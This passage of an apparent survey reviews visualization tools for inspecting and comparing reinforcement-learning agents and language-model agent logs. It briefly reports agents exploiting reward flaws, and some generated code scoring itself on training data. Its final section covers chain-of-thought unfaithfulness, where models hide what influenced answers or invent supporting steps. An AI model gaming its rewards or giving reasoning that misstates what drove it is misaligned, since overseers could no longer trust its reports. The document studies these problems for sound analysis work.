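If the forced action comes out 1.5 points better, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.5, so the true difference might be zero. Watching one replay of each, as people naturally do, gives a standard error of 14. To reduce the standard error to 0.5, she needs 800 runs of each kind.

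Fewer runs are needed if they are paired and both members of a pair use the same random numbers, so that the same enemy appears at the same moment in both. If the returns within pairs have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error with 200 pairs is √(2 × 10² × 0.25/200) = 0.5. The benefit shrinks if the two runs soon diverge, because the same random number may then control a different event in each run.

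Testing every step of an episode also risks false positives. If an analyst forces a different action at each of 50 steps and none of these changes has a real effect, two or three of the differences will probably still exceed two standard errors. She should repeat the test for those steps with new runs before explaining the differences.

Even a precise result depends on how the agent acts afterwards. StackBot may never have carried two boxes, so if Gary forces it to pick up the second one, it may wander about with both. The simulations would then give a low return, although a more competent agent could have finished sooner. That return would justify StackBot's caution given its own limitations, but would not show that carrying two boxes is a bad idea.

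### States that cannot occur

Impossible inputs to an agent can be harder to notice than the blood pressure of 0 in Emma's example. An Atari agent receives four successive screens as input. If an analyst moves the ball only in the latest one, the ball appears to jump, and the agent's reaction may be unrelated to how it treats a ball in that position. The analyst would have to place the ball correctly in all four screens.

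With a recurrent agent, the edit can also conflict with the hidden state. When the corridor robot arrives at the shelf without a parcel and the analyst edits the observation to "empty shelf", the hidden state and the edited observation may never have occurred together in training. If the robot then behaves strangely, she can't tell whether the missing parcel or the unfamiliar combination is the cause.

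It is safer to change the environment and let it produce the observations, as Toybox does. The analyst can move the ball, run the game for a few steps so that the screens and the memory reflect the change, and then record the agent's response. The resulting images are consistent with the game but not necessarily realistic. In one of the Amidar tests, the displayed score started at 3,000 and fell at every step, which never happens in normal play. An agent's failure under those conditions shows that it is sensitive to the display, but not that it would fail in an ordinary game.

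Restarting from the middle of an episode requires a complete copy of the environment, including variables that never appear on screen, such as timers. If the agent is recurrent, the analyst also has to save its hidden state, because restarting with an empty memory puts the agent in a different situation even if the screen is identical. To test the saved copy, she can restore it, including the state of the random number generator, change nothing, and confirm that the run matches the original step by step.

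Most video games can meet these requirements. A physical robot can return to roughly the same position, but not to exactly the same friction, battery charge and camera noise. A hospital can't return a patient to an earlier state and try another drug. The usual substitute is a simulator built from recorded data, but its predictions are least reliable for actions that doctors rarely chose, which are often the ones people want to test.

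## Comparing checkpoints, policies and training runs

A what-if test compares two versions of one decision, but engineers more often need to compare whole models, such as two checkpoints, two finished policies, or dozens of training runs with different settings. A display can put them side by side (juxtaposition), draw them over one another (superposition), or show only a computed difference (explicit encoding). *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison* (2018), which uses these terms, advises designers to work out first whether the comparison is hard because of the number of items, their size, or the complexity of their relationships.

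### Side by side, overlaid or subtracted

Suppose that two agents play the same short game and that agent B reaches the goal one step later than agent A.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A minus B | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

If each agent has its own chart, the analyst has to remember where the peak was in one chart while looking at another. In an episode of 2,000 steps, she would miss a delay of one step. Overlaying the curves makes the delay easier to see, but the curves of thirty agents would be hard to tell apart. An overlay also needs a common scale, which agents trained with different reward functions don't have.

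The computed difference makes steps 3 and 4 easy to find, but it shows one short delay as two large disagreements. It also hides the original values, so 10 − 0 and 510 − 500 look the same. Dynamic time warping would remove the false disagreements but also hide the delay.

Many tools therefore combine layouts. Few studies have measured which layout works best for a given task. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* reviews 127 papers on the three layouts, and only 15 of the papers include quantitative user studies.

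### Watching layers settle during training

The simplest case is comparing one classifier at different points in its training. *DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) shows which layers are still changing, so an engineer can inspect the stable ones without waiting for training to finish.

The program samples small patches of the training images and records how strongly each filter in a layer responds to them. It converts the responses to a patch into shares that add up to 1, then computes their perplexity, the effective number of active filters. With four filters, the results look like this:

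| Responses of the four filters | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 1, 0 | 2.4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 |

A histogram shows the perplexities of all the sampled patches, and a second one shows the change in each bar, with green for increases and red for decreases. If the first histogram shifts to the left, the filters are becoming more selective. When it stops changing, the program treats the layer as stable.

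In a network for handwritten digits, the first layer became more selective after ten training batches while the second became less so, apparently in response to changes in the first. By 300 batches, the first layer was stable and the second was changing only slightly.

A stable histogram doesn't guarantee stable filters, because two filters could exchange the patterns they detect without changing any perplexity. Low perplexity can also be misleading. If the same filter alone responded to every patch, the layer would have a perfect perplexity of 1 but couldn't distinguish one patch from another. DeepEyes has a separate heatmap for this problem that shows each filter's strongest response and how often it is active.

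The heatmap showed that 10 of the 20 filters in the first layer of the digit network barely responded to anything. Pezzotti and colleagues halved that layer and cut a later one from 500 filters to 100, and accuracy stayed at 98.2%. They also removed a whole layer from a network that finds dividing cells in tumour tissue, and its accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The developers of that network had already reached the same conclusion by trial and error. These results show that the networks were too large, but not how much the displays helped, because nobody tried cutting the same number of filters without using the displays.

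DeepEyes draws its patches from the same training set throughout, so a shift in a histogram must come from the network or from sampling. An agent has no fixed training set, so if the submarine in Seaquest starts reaching new depths, the histogram may shift even when no filter has changed. An engineer can avoid this by storing a fixed set of observations and running every checkpoint on them.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

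Like the two corridor robots, agents with the same average reward can behave very differently. Here are three invented delivery robots:

| Policy | Route | Returns in ten episodes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Around the car park | 10 every time | 10 |
| B | Across a busy road | 12 nine times, −8 once | 10 |
| C | Around the car park, through a flower bed | 10 every time | 10 |

Plotting all the returns instead of the average distinguishes B from the others. An analyst has to look at the routes to tell A from C, because the reward function ignores flower beds.

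Saldanha and colleagues designed ReLVis to compare training runs. They point out that an agent may exploit a flaw in its reward function, and that scores aren't directly comparable between runs with different reward functions. Their system links each run's settings, such as the learning rate, to its rewards and to small pictures of the agent's behaviour. They developed it using 249 runs of six control tasks, with about 51,500 episodes and 12 million observations.

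Each picture, called a squiggle, is a thumbnail of an episode. The program projects the observations onto two dimensions with PCA and connects the points in order. All the runs of a task share one projection, so similar shapes should mean similar behaviour. If the behaviour repeats, as in walking, the program estimates the length of a cycle and draws only one cycle from the middle of the episode.

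For each run, the overview shows a small reward curve and five squiggles, one for the episode with the median reward at each stage of training. Other displays arrange the squiggles by reward and episode number, or by similarity, and a heatmap shows how the mix of behaviours changes during training. Selecting an episode shows its video and the curves of its states and actions. Users can plot the curves of several episodes on one chart.

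### Three uses of ReLVis

In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The runs with the highest learning rate were the least stable, and those with the lowest improved more slowly. The squiggles and videos showed three successful strategies: a single swing to the top, a double swing, and keeping the pendulum upright when it started that way. The double swing appeared earliest in training. A reward curve would show the improvement but not the change of strategy.

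In the mountain car task, a car has to build up momentum on one hill to climb another. Saldanha and colleagues compared a sparse reward, which the car earns only at the goal, with one based on the car's height. The car learned to back up the neighbouring hill first when trained with the sparse reward, but mostly pushed forward and performed less consistently with the height reward.

The difference in the action curves is informative, but the comparison of consistency is weaker. The height reward depends on the whole path, so it can vary even if the car reaches the goal every time. The share of episodes that reach the goal would be a fairer measure.

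The third agent was a two-legged robot that had to walk over uneven ground. It learned a good gait but later went back to failed behaviours. Because its behaviour changed so quickly, Saldanha and colleagues suggested a lower learning rate, but they don't report testing this.

The thumbnails can also hide differences between gaits and how often the robot falls. The walking robot's observations have 24 dimensions, so two gaits could differ mainly in directions that the projection discards. If the robot falls in 40 of 100 episodes at some stage, the episode with the median reward may still be a successful walk. An analyst who sees a promising link between a setting and a behaviour should repeat the run with several random seeds, since chance can make one run look better than another.

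*AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) searches automatically through algorithms and settings, then helps users evaluate the resulting agents. Data scientists who tried the system reported more trust in the agents. Automatic search makes good comparison more important because it selects whatever scores well, including agents that take shortcuts their designers didn't intend.

### Finding where two policies disagree

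Thumbnails show how each policy behaved in its own episodes, but not what it would have done in a situation that only the other policy reached. RIVA, which Metz, Schlegel and colleagues (2022) present in *A Comprehensive Workflow for Effective Imitation and Reinforcement Learning with Visual Analytics*, lets users save any state as a test case and try several agents in it. The system covers the whole process from designing the environment to evaluation, and includes a browser for runs and checkpoints. It also supports imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recorded demonstrations. The researchers applied RIVA with a domain expert to the movements of fish schools and found it highly effective, but they report no controlled comparison with other tools.

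With saved test cases, somebody has to guess which situations will be revealing. Amitai and Amir search for them automatically. Their DISAGREEMENTS algorithm runs one policy, the leader, and asks the other, the disagreer, what it would do in each state. When the two choose different actions, the program does the following:

1. It lets the disagreer play on alone for a fixed number of steps and records the states.
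2. It restores the simulation to the state where the policies disagreed.
3. It lets the leader continue until the next disagreement.

The program later pairs each of the disagreer's detours with the leader's path from the same state. It then repeats the procedure with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which parts of the game the comparison covers. VISITOR's decision points depend on merging similar states, but the two paths in each pair here start from exactly the same state.

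There can be far too many disagreements to watch, and many are harmless because the paths soon meet again. The program therefore ranks the disagreements by where they lead. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1:

Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ there. The program adds the two agents' values together and compares the last state on each path:

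importance = |V(last state of the leader) − V(last state of the disagreer)|

Here are three cases, with the leader's value first in each pair:

| Last state of the leader | Last state of the disagreer | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 + 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 + 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.7 (the paths meet again) | 0 |
| 0.9 + 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 | 0 |

The measure works well in the first two cases. In the third, each agent strongly prefers its own result and the two preferences cancel out, so the summary would omit a disagreement that shows the agents have different goals. The measure is better at identifying the more competent of two agents than at finding differences in their goals.

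*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) addresses differences in preferences more directly. It uses the same procedure to collect disagreements and the states each policy reaches afterwards, then contrasts the agents' preferences based on these data.

### What viewers learned from disagreements

Amitai and Amir first tested their disagreement summaries on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points over ten games. Each of the 74 participants saw either disagreement summaries, which showed both agents at once, or separate HIGHLIGHTS videos of each agent, and then chose the better agent in each pair.

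Participants who saw disagreements made the correct choice significantly more often for all three pairs. Some who saw HIGHLIGHTS thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because of one clip in which it hopped back and forth between logs. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

This is good evidence that the whole design helps people choose, but the disagreement summaries differed in two ways at once, using different situations and showing both agents together. A control group that saw both agents start from the same randomly chosen states would show how much the choice of situations matters. The correct answer for the two weaker agents is also less certain, since their averages were close and came from only ten games each.

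In another experiment, 45 people compared agents driving on a motorway. The agents' reward functions favoured different traits, such as speed or keeping a distance from other cars, and participants had to say which agent showed each trait more strongly. Disagreements led to significantly more correct answers than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents. Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to an unlucky HIGHLIGHTS summary, in which every clip showed one agent in the same lane. For the other pair, HIGHLIGHTS did somewhat better on one question, though not significantly. This weaker result would fit with the ranking missing differences in goals, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

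### Comparing groups to train an agent

Comparison can also change an agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people watch two clips of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent then trains on the predicted rewards. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers clip i to clip j is

P(i over j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

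where R is the reward model's estimate for the whole clip. If the estimates are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the estimates to make the recorded choices more likely.

Training an agent from human comparisons of pairs of clips can take over 700 comparisons, even for a task as simple as making a robot walk forward. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets people compare groups of clips instead. Like DQNViz, the program measures the similarity of clips with dynamic time warping and groups similar ones into a hierarchy. A circular chart shows single clips on the inside and increasingly large groups towards the outside. Users click on a group to open its videos, place two groups side by side, remove clips that don't belong, and choose the better group.

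Coloured lines across the chart show which clips the user has already compared. Grey lines suggest new comparisons on which three reward models disagree. The display leaves out the predicted rewards so that they don't influence the user.

One judgement comparing a group of m clips with a group of n clips produces max(m, n) preference pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. Groups of 8 and 5, for example, give 8 pairs. An earlier system used all m × n combinations, which would give 40 pairs for the same groups. Kompatscher and colleagues tried this too, but the resulting policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

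With the system, a simulated one-legged robot learned a double backflip in about 35 minutes from 1,032 preference pairs, without a hand-written reward function.

### Simulated raters and ten experts

Kompatscher and colleagues compared three simulated raters on six tasks, with five training runs for each. One rater judged pairs, another judged groups that the program suggested, and the third selected the groups it judged.

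| Simulated rater | Pairs produced, on average | Gain in normalised reward over pairwise rating | Mean normalised reward with equal numbers of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 400 | – | 0.582 |
| Suggested groups | 1,209 | 41.3%, not significant | −0.003 |
| Self-selected groups | 690 | 69.34%, significant | 0.920 |

The abstract gives the 69.34% as an increase in the agents' returns. The paper puts the difference between the two group methods at 28.04%, which is exactly 69.34 − 41.3, so the figures seem to be points on a normalised scale rather than relative increases.

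The last column suggests that the choice of groups matters more than the number of pairs. With the same number of pairs, suggested groups did significantly worse than pairwise rating. Self-selected groups did better, but not significantly (p = 0.078). The rater that selected its own groups also had an unrealistic advantage, because it selected them by their true average reward, which a person can only guess by watching.

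The test with real people is more informative about the interface. Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with each tool, giving feedback to teach the one-legged robot to move right, with height as a tiebreaker.

| | Pairwise | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained agents | 648 | 1,043 |

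Participants produced 86.7% more preference pairs with the group tool. Agents trained on those pairs were better in seven of ten cases, but the difference in reward was not significant. Participants found the tool more efficient and useful but harder to use, and some described it as more mentally demanding.

Counting pairs overstates the information gained. Eight pairs from one group judgement all depend on the same decision, so if the person misjudges the groups, all eight may be wrong.

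### When one label covers different behaviours

Even a correct judgement about two groups can produce wrong pairs. Suppose a person would score the clips in group P at 8, 8, 7, 7 and 1, and those in group Q at 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3. P has the better average, 6.2 against 4.2, so she prefers it. The program then makes five pairs, and in one of them the clip worth 1 is labelled better than a clip from Q. She would have chosen the opposite if she had seen those two clips alone. Using all 25 possible pairs would leave the error rate at 20%, because five of them would be wrong.

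Clustering reduces this risk only if clips with similar movements also deserve similar judgements. In ten test cases, true reward varied less within the program's groups than within groups made from PCA or t-SNE maps. But the program compares joint angles and positions, and a person may care about something that barely changes these measurements, such as a foot scraping the floor. The resulting errors may also be worse than random ones. If the highest jumps tend to end in a fall, and the falls are in preferred groups, the reward model may learn to reward falling.

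If the user removes the clip worth 1 from group P, all the remaining pairs are correct. But she has to watch every clip to find it, which uses up some of the time grouping saves. Kompatscher and colleagues acknowledge that users who give coarse feedback can add noise, and they recommend fewer than 200 clips per round. The low error rate in their study is encouraging, but the participants had a simple rule to follow. Mixed groups might be harder to spot when the goal is subtler, such as a natural walk.

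A user can estimate the error rate by judging some of the generated pairs individually. If she disagrees with 5 out of 50, the rate is probably between 3% and 22%. If most of those errors come from one branch of the hierarchy, she can split that branch into smaller groups and judge them again.

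## Trajectories of language-model agents

A language model is a transformer that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a file search or a command line, and the model writes a message or a tool call. The program executes the call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model. The trajectory is therefore a text log, which cannot be drawn directly with any of the earlier displays.

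### What counts as a step

The terms of reinforcement learning still apply. The observation oₜ is all the text so far, and the action aₜ is the message or tool call the model writes next. If xₜ is the result of that action, the next observation is

oₜ₊₁ = oₜ + aₜ + xₜ

where + joins pieces of text. The environment's state includes files, websites and databases, but the model sees only what its tools return. The observation also keeps growing. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the observation after 50 steps has 50,000 tokens, and 49,000 of them were already in the previous one.

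A language model in place of the corridor robot could distinguish its two visits to the empty cell, because its input on the second visit would include the line about picking up the parcel. It could lose this information if the program shortened old text to stay within the model's input limit.

Several earlier designs carry over. A log has an order, so it can have a timeline with linked views, and an analyst can still group similar stretches and compare runs. But those designs relied on three things that a log usually lacks:

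| Missing | Earlier use | Difficulty with text |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical state | Paddle curves and dynamic time warping in DQNViz | A message has no position to plot and no obvious distance from another message |
| A fixed set of actions | Pattern search over strings of digits | Two differently worded commands may do the same thing |
| A reward at each step | Reward curves for finding the interesting moments | Many tasks have one result at the end |

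Most of these agents also lack the value estimates that HIGHLIGHTS uses to rank moments. Designers must therefore convert the log into numbers, categories or links before drawing it.

### AgentLens and the summarised day

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented *AgentLens*, which was to their knowledge the first visual analytics system for such agents. They applied it to Reverie, a simulated town where 25 language-model agents go about their day and talk to each other.

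A separate language model condenses everything an agent did at one time point into a short description and an emoji. A text-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, then converts each description into 1,536 numbers. To divide the day into activities, the program looks for points where these vectors change. The similarity k of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The cost of a stretch of n vectors is

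c = Σ k(eₜ, eₜ) − (1/n) Σ k(eₛ, eₜ)

The first sum covers the n vectors and the second covers all n² ordered pairs. The cost is 0 if all the vectors point the same way. The program slides a window along the timeline and computes how much the cost would fall if it cut the window in two:

d = c(window) − c(left half) − c(right half)

Suppose the window contains two identical descriptions of sleeping followed by two identical descriptions of writing, and the sleeping vectors are at right angles to the writing vectors. The window has a cost of 4 − 8/4 = 2 and each half has a cost of 2 − 4/2 = 0, so d is 2 and the program cuts there. With four identical descriptions, d would be 0. This method divided one writer agent's morning of 4,000 time points into five activities. When Lu and colleagues applied it again to "dedicated writing", it found five smaller activities, including "brainstorm".

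The display draws each agent as a curve, with time on the horizontal axis and location on the vertical axis. Curves move closer together when agents interact. Clicking a curve shows the events at that moment, including the prompt behind each decision, and moves a replay of the town to the same place and time.

The program also suggests what caused an operation. If the log doesn't record which memory the operation used, the program links it to every earlier operation with sufficiently similar text. Similar text is weak evidence of a cause, because two agents who read the same poster would produce similar entries without influencing each other. In one usage scenario, an agent named Ayesha told another agent about a Valentine's Day party, and the program traced this to an earlier conversation with the host. That explanation is convincing mainly because Ayesha's initial settings did not mention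 the party.

Fourteen participants used AgentLens and a baseline that showed a replay and plain text, in random order. They were faster and more accurate with AgentLens. For one question about the cause of a behaviour, the average time was 72% lower with AgentLens, and over 42% of participants failed to answer it with the baseline. The study measured how well people found answers, but not how many of the suggested links were real causes.

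### Solution attempts as trees

Some agents switch between several lines of work. AIDE, which writes machine learning programs, produces 30 solutions per run. It starts with five drafts, then chooses at random between debugging a failed program and improving the best one so far. A timeline might therefore show attempts that came from different drafts next to each other.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw each run as a tree in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*. Each node is a solution, and its parent is the solution it modifies. A node is green if the solution ran successfully and red if it failed. A number gives the score, an arc shows the running time, and a thicker link means that more lines of code changed. An extra root joins the drafts into one tree and shows the share of failures as a pie chart.

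The system compares these runs at three levels:

| Level | What the analyst compares | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Two solutions | Highlight the changed lines, and compute a similarity score that ignores superficial changes |
| Process | Runs of the same language model | Count the edits that turn one tree into another, then cluster the trees |
| Language model | Code from different models | Project text embeddings of the code, and count the packages each model uses |

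To compute the similarity score, the program parses the code into a syntax tree, removes comments and print commands, and gives variables standard names. After these steps, `total = a + b` and `x = p + q` are identical.

The main example runs five language models 20 times each on a competition to predict house prices, producing 100 trees and 3,000 programs. One model failed far more often than the others because, as the package counts show, it kept using LightGBM, which was not installed. One expert pointed out that the model might be inflexible rather than worse, since much of its code might have worked if the package had been available.

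The displays also revealed wasted work. In one run, seven attempts to improve the same solution produced functionally identical code. In others, the agent reintroduced a bug it had already fixed, because its debugging prompt included only the solution it was working on. The experts proposed adding a list of known bugs to the prompt. They also changed the agent to choose which solution to improve at random, with higher probabilities for better scores, instead of always choosing the best one. For example, if two solutions have errors of 0.121 and 0.124, a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 would pick the first 57% of the time and the second 43%.

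Wang and colleagues report that this change led to better solutions in certain applications, but give no figures. The rest of the evaluation consists of case studies with five machine learning scientists, two of whom had helped define the system's requirements. The evidence that the tool reveals real faults is still good, because anyone can check the log for repeated code and missing packages.

AIDE is unusual in having a score for each working solution, but the generated code computes that score itself. One expert found programs that measured performance on the training data instead of the validation data. The tree could then mark a poor solution as the best, and the agent would go on to improve it. Wang and colleagues suggest letting users supply separate scoring code.

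### Repeated runs aligned by information

Trees work for comparing solutions to a programming problem, but other agents may reach the same goal through quite different sequences of actions. *InconLens* compares repeated runs by the information the agents obtain. For example, one run might read a share price from a website, while another might write a script to fetch it. Dynamic time warping applied to their actions would show little similarity, even though both runs obtain the price.

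The system is for teams of agents in which one agent, the orchestrator, gives the others instructions. It proceeds in four stages:

1. It extracts the orchestrator's messages from each run, since they describe the current aim with less clutter than the other agents' logs.
2. It embeds the messages and cuts the sequence wherever the similarity between neighbours falls below a threshold. If the similarities between five messages are 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.88 and the threshold is 0.6, it cuts between the third and fourth.
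3. A language model summarises each segment, and the program merges similar summaries into proposed milestones, called information nodes.
4. The developer renames, merges, splits or deletes these proposals.

A language model then judges which milestones each run reached. The display is a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band shows how many runs moved from one milestone to the next. Green bands show successes, red bands show failures, and orange bands show failures from which the agents recovered. Clicking a band opens the aligned actions of the runs, and from there the developer can open the original log.

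In the case study, a developer examined five attempts by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system, to rebalance an investment portfolio. None completed the task. The developer saw in the summary of errors that agents kept searching the web without progress, and found in the log that the sites had begun requiring visitors to prove they were human. Runs that switched to a script got further. The developer suggested detecting such stalls and changing strategy sooner.

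She had also helped design the tool. Five other developers later worked through the same case and said that the tool made diagnosis easier, but they did not compare it with another tool. The case study is useful because the log confirms the cause of the stall, though nobody reports testing the proposed remedy.

The method favours milestones that recur across runs. If an agent deletes an important file in only one run, that event may not get a milestone unless the developer adds one. *InconLens* also acknowledges that common milestones are hard to find when runs diverge widely.

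### One log as a graph of dependencies

Here is an invented log of a coding agent that has to correct the total in an online shop:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "total" | `shop/cart.py`, `tests/test_cart.py` |
| 2 | Open `shop/cart.py` | Code that adds up prices, with a comment mentioning `docs/rules.md` |
| 3 | Run `tests/test_cart.py` | Failed: expected 90, got 100 |
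| 4 | Open `docs/rules.md` | "Members get a discount of 10%" |
| 5 | Edit `shop/cart.py`: set discount factor to 0.09 | Saved |
| 6 | Run `tests/test_cart.py` | Failed: expected 90, got 9 |
| 7 | Edit `shop/cart.py`: set discount factor to 0.9 | Saved |
| 8 | Run `tests/test_cart.py` | Passed |

The order alone doesn't show which earlier results a step used. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, reconstruct these dependencies. Their program extracts identifying strings, such as filenames and web addresses, from each result. If a later call contains one of these strings, the program draws a link from the earlier result to that call. Applied to the invented log, this rule gives seven links:

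| Result | String | Later calls that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | `shop/cart.py` | Steps 2, 5 and 7 |
| Step 1 | `tests/test_cart.py` | Steps 3, 6 and 8 |
| Step 2 | `docs/rules.md` | Step 4 |

All seven are correct, but the graph makes the first search look like the source of almost everything. It has no link from the edit at step 5 to the test at step 6, because the test command doesn't name the edited file and the edit returned only "Saved". It also has no link from the failed test to the second edit, although the failure probably prompted that edit.

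To find weaker connections, the program first looks for shared words and values, so "discount" would suggest a link from step 4 to both edits. A language model then reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The program rejects changes that refer to missing items, break the rules for connecting calls and results, or go backward in time. These checks would reject a link from step 8 to step 2, but not a false link that goes forward in time. The graph keeps exact, suggested and model-edited links distinct, so the analyst can see which ones need checking.

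To compare runs, AgentTrails merges their graphs into one. It scores the similarity of two calls as a weighted average over features such as the tool, the structure of inputs and outputs, and the neighbouring nodes. For example, if these three features score 1, 1 and 0.4, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the similarity is 0.82. AgentTrails clusters similar calls and draws each cluster as a single node. Larger nodes and thicker links represent more runs, and colour shows which runs they came from.

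Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics calculation and an analysis of genetic data. In the genetic analysis, the best of three runs followed a short path and the other two took detours, but three runs are too few to show that the detours lowered the scores. There is no user study. The team has marked 234 correct links in 10 logs by hand and calls the first results promising, but has not yet published accuracy figures.

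### The same log as phases

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) uses fixed rules to label each action in an agent's log as localization (finding the fault), patch (changing the code), validation (checking the change) or general. The label depends on context, so a test counts as localization before an edit and as validation afterwards.

In the invented log, steps 1 to 4 are localization, steps 5 and 7 are patches, and steps 6 and 8 are validation. The program merges repeated actions, so the three test runs become one node with the colours of both localization and validation. The two edits differ, so they remain separate. The eight steps become six nodes, with arrows showing the order of execution. Clicking a node shows the agent's written reasoning, its action and the result for each step in it.

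To compare many runs, the program collapses neighbouring steps in the same phase. This run becomes

localization → patch → validation → patch → validation

and a Sankey diagram combines such paths from different runs. The cycle of editing and testing, which the exact links missed, is now easy to see. But the phases do not show that the agent found the discount rule through a comment in the code. A run that edited the wrong function and then ran an irrelevant test could also have the same path. Neither picture explains the second edit, which corrected 0.09 to 0.9, so the analyst still has to read steps 5 to 7.

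Jyu and colleagues converted the logs of 3,973 runs by software agents into graphs. The logs averaged 35,664 lines, and the graphs averaged about 35 nodes. Merging repeated actions reduced the graphs by only 15% on average, so most of the compression comes from hiding the text of each step until the user clicks on it.

In one study, five people searched sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a result longer than 20,000 characters. They answered 2 of 25 questions correctly with a command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with Graphectory Viewer. The difference is large, but everyone used the command-line viewer first and so had practised the tasks before using Graphectory Viewer. They could also have answered most of these questions with a short script. The study shows that people can find unusual runs with Graphectory Viewer, but participants did not have to explain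 why a run failed.

### The cost of labels and the errors in them

Rules can detect a test command, but they cannot easily detect whether an agent misunderstood the result. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets people add such judgements. It divides each step into a thought, an action and a result, and the user labels the relations between them using a set of 12 labels, including "repetition", "no influence" and "misinterpretation". If a test fails and the agent's next thought treats it as a success, the user can label the relation a misinterpretation and later filter the graph for other misinterpretations.

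Five researchers who tried TraceView found it more efficient than raw logs. Their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5, with a median of 4.

Labelling by hand is slow. Sajadi and colleagues cite a study by Bouzenia and Pradel, who labelled about 14,000 pairs of components in 120 runs. The first round of labelling took months. At the same number of pairs per run, the 3,973 runs in the Graphectory collection would contain about 460,000 pairs. Labelling them at one minute per pair would take nearly four years of full-time work.

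Some logs are too large for a person to read in full. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studied about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Spending ten seconds on each would take a person 194 hours. METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

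Most of the log viewers also use a language model somewhere:

| System | What a language model writes | What an analyst can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | A description of each time point | Raw events |
| Coding-agent system | Reports on solutions, and summaries of how groups of code differ | Code, results and package counts |
| InconLens | Proposed milestones, judgements of completion, summaries of errors | Original logs |
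| AgentTrails | Changes to the dependency graph, and explanations | Marked link types, tool inputs and outputs |
| Graphectory Viewer | None of the phase labels | Full text of each step |
| TraceView | None of the relation labels | Source text for each label |

When misinterpretations are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps contain a misinterpretation, and a language model detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of the other steps. It will flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its warnings are correct. An analyst can still use them to choose which steps to read, but a chart of flagged misinterpretations per run would mostly show false alarms.

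*InconLens* suggests running the judgement several times and taking a vote. If each judgement is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. But the same model given the same log will often make the same mistake, in which case voting changes little.

Links from a summary to the original text let an analyst catch false statements. Omissions are harder to detect, because she has no reason to open a step that the summary doesn't mention. She can find some omissions by reading a random sample of steps before looking at their labels.

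### Stated reasoning and actual computation

Even an accurate summary may repeat a misleading explanation from the agent itself. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is part of the model's output, although it looks like the record of internal states that analysts of game-playing agents lacked.

Several experiments have found that a language model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Turpin et al. (2023) and Chen et al. (2025) put hints in prompts, and models frequently used the hints without mentioning them, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. The same review cites a 2026 study by Boppana et al. in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes cases from Anthropic's study of its model Claude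 3.5 Haiku in which the model invented plausible steps to support an answer it had been given. The invention was visible in a graph of the model's internal features but not in the text.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than comparable models without such training, although the study tested only one kind of hint. The paper also warns that a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors. Long agent tasks may well require the model to write down intermediate results, so its notes could be more informative there than on short questions, but the hint experiments do not settle this.

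An analyst can't tell from coherence alone whether a model used its written steps to reach its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training* (2026) distinguishes two tests. The weaker one checks whether the steps are correct and lead to the right answer, which a model could pass without using them to find that answer. The stronger one changes a step and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

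In the invented log, suppose the agent writes "The factor should be 0.9" before its second edit. An analyst could restore the files and text from that moment, change the sentence to "The factor should be 0.8" and let the agent continue. If it writes 0.8 into the code, it used the sentence. If it still writes 0.9, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have noticed from the test result that 0.8 was wrong and corrected it. Repeating the experiment without the failed test result would help distinguish these explanations.

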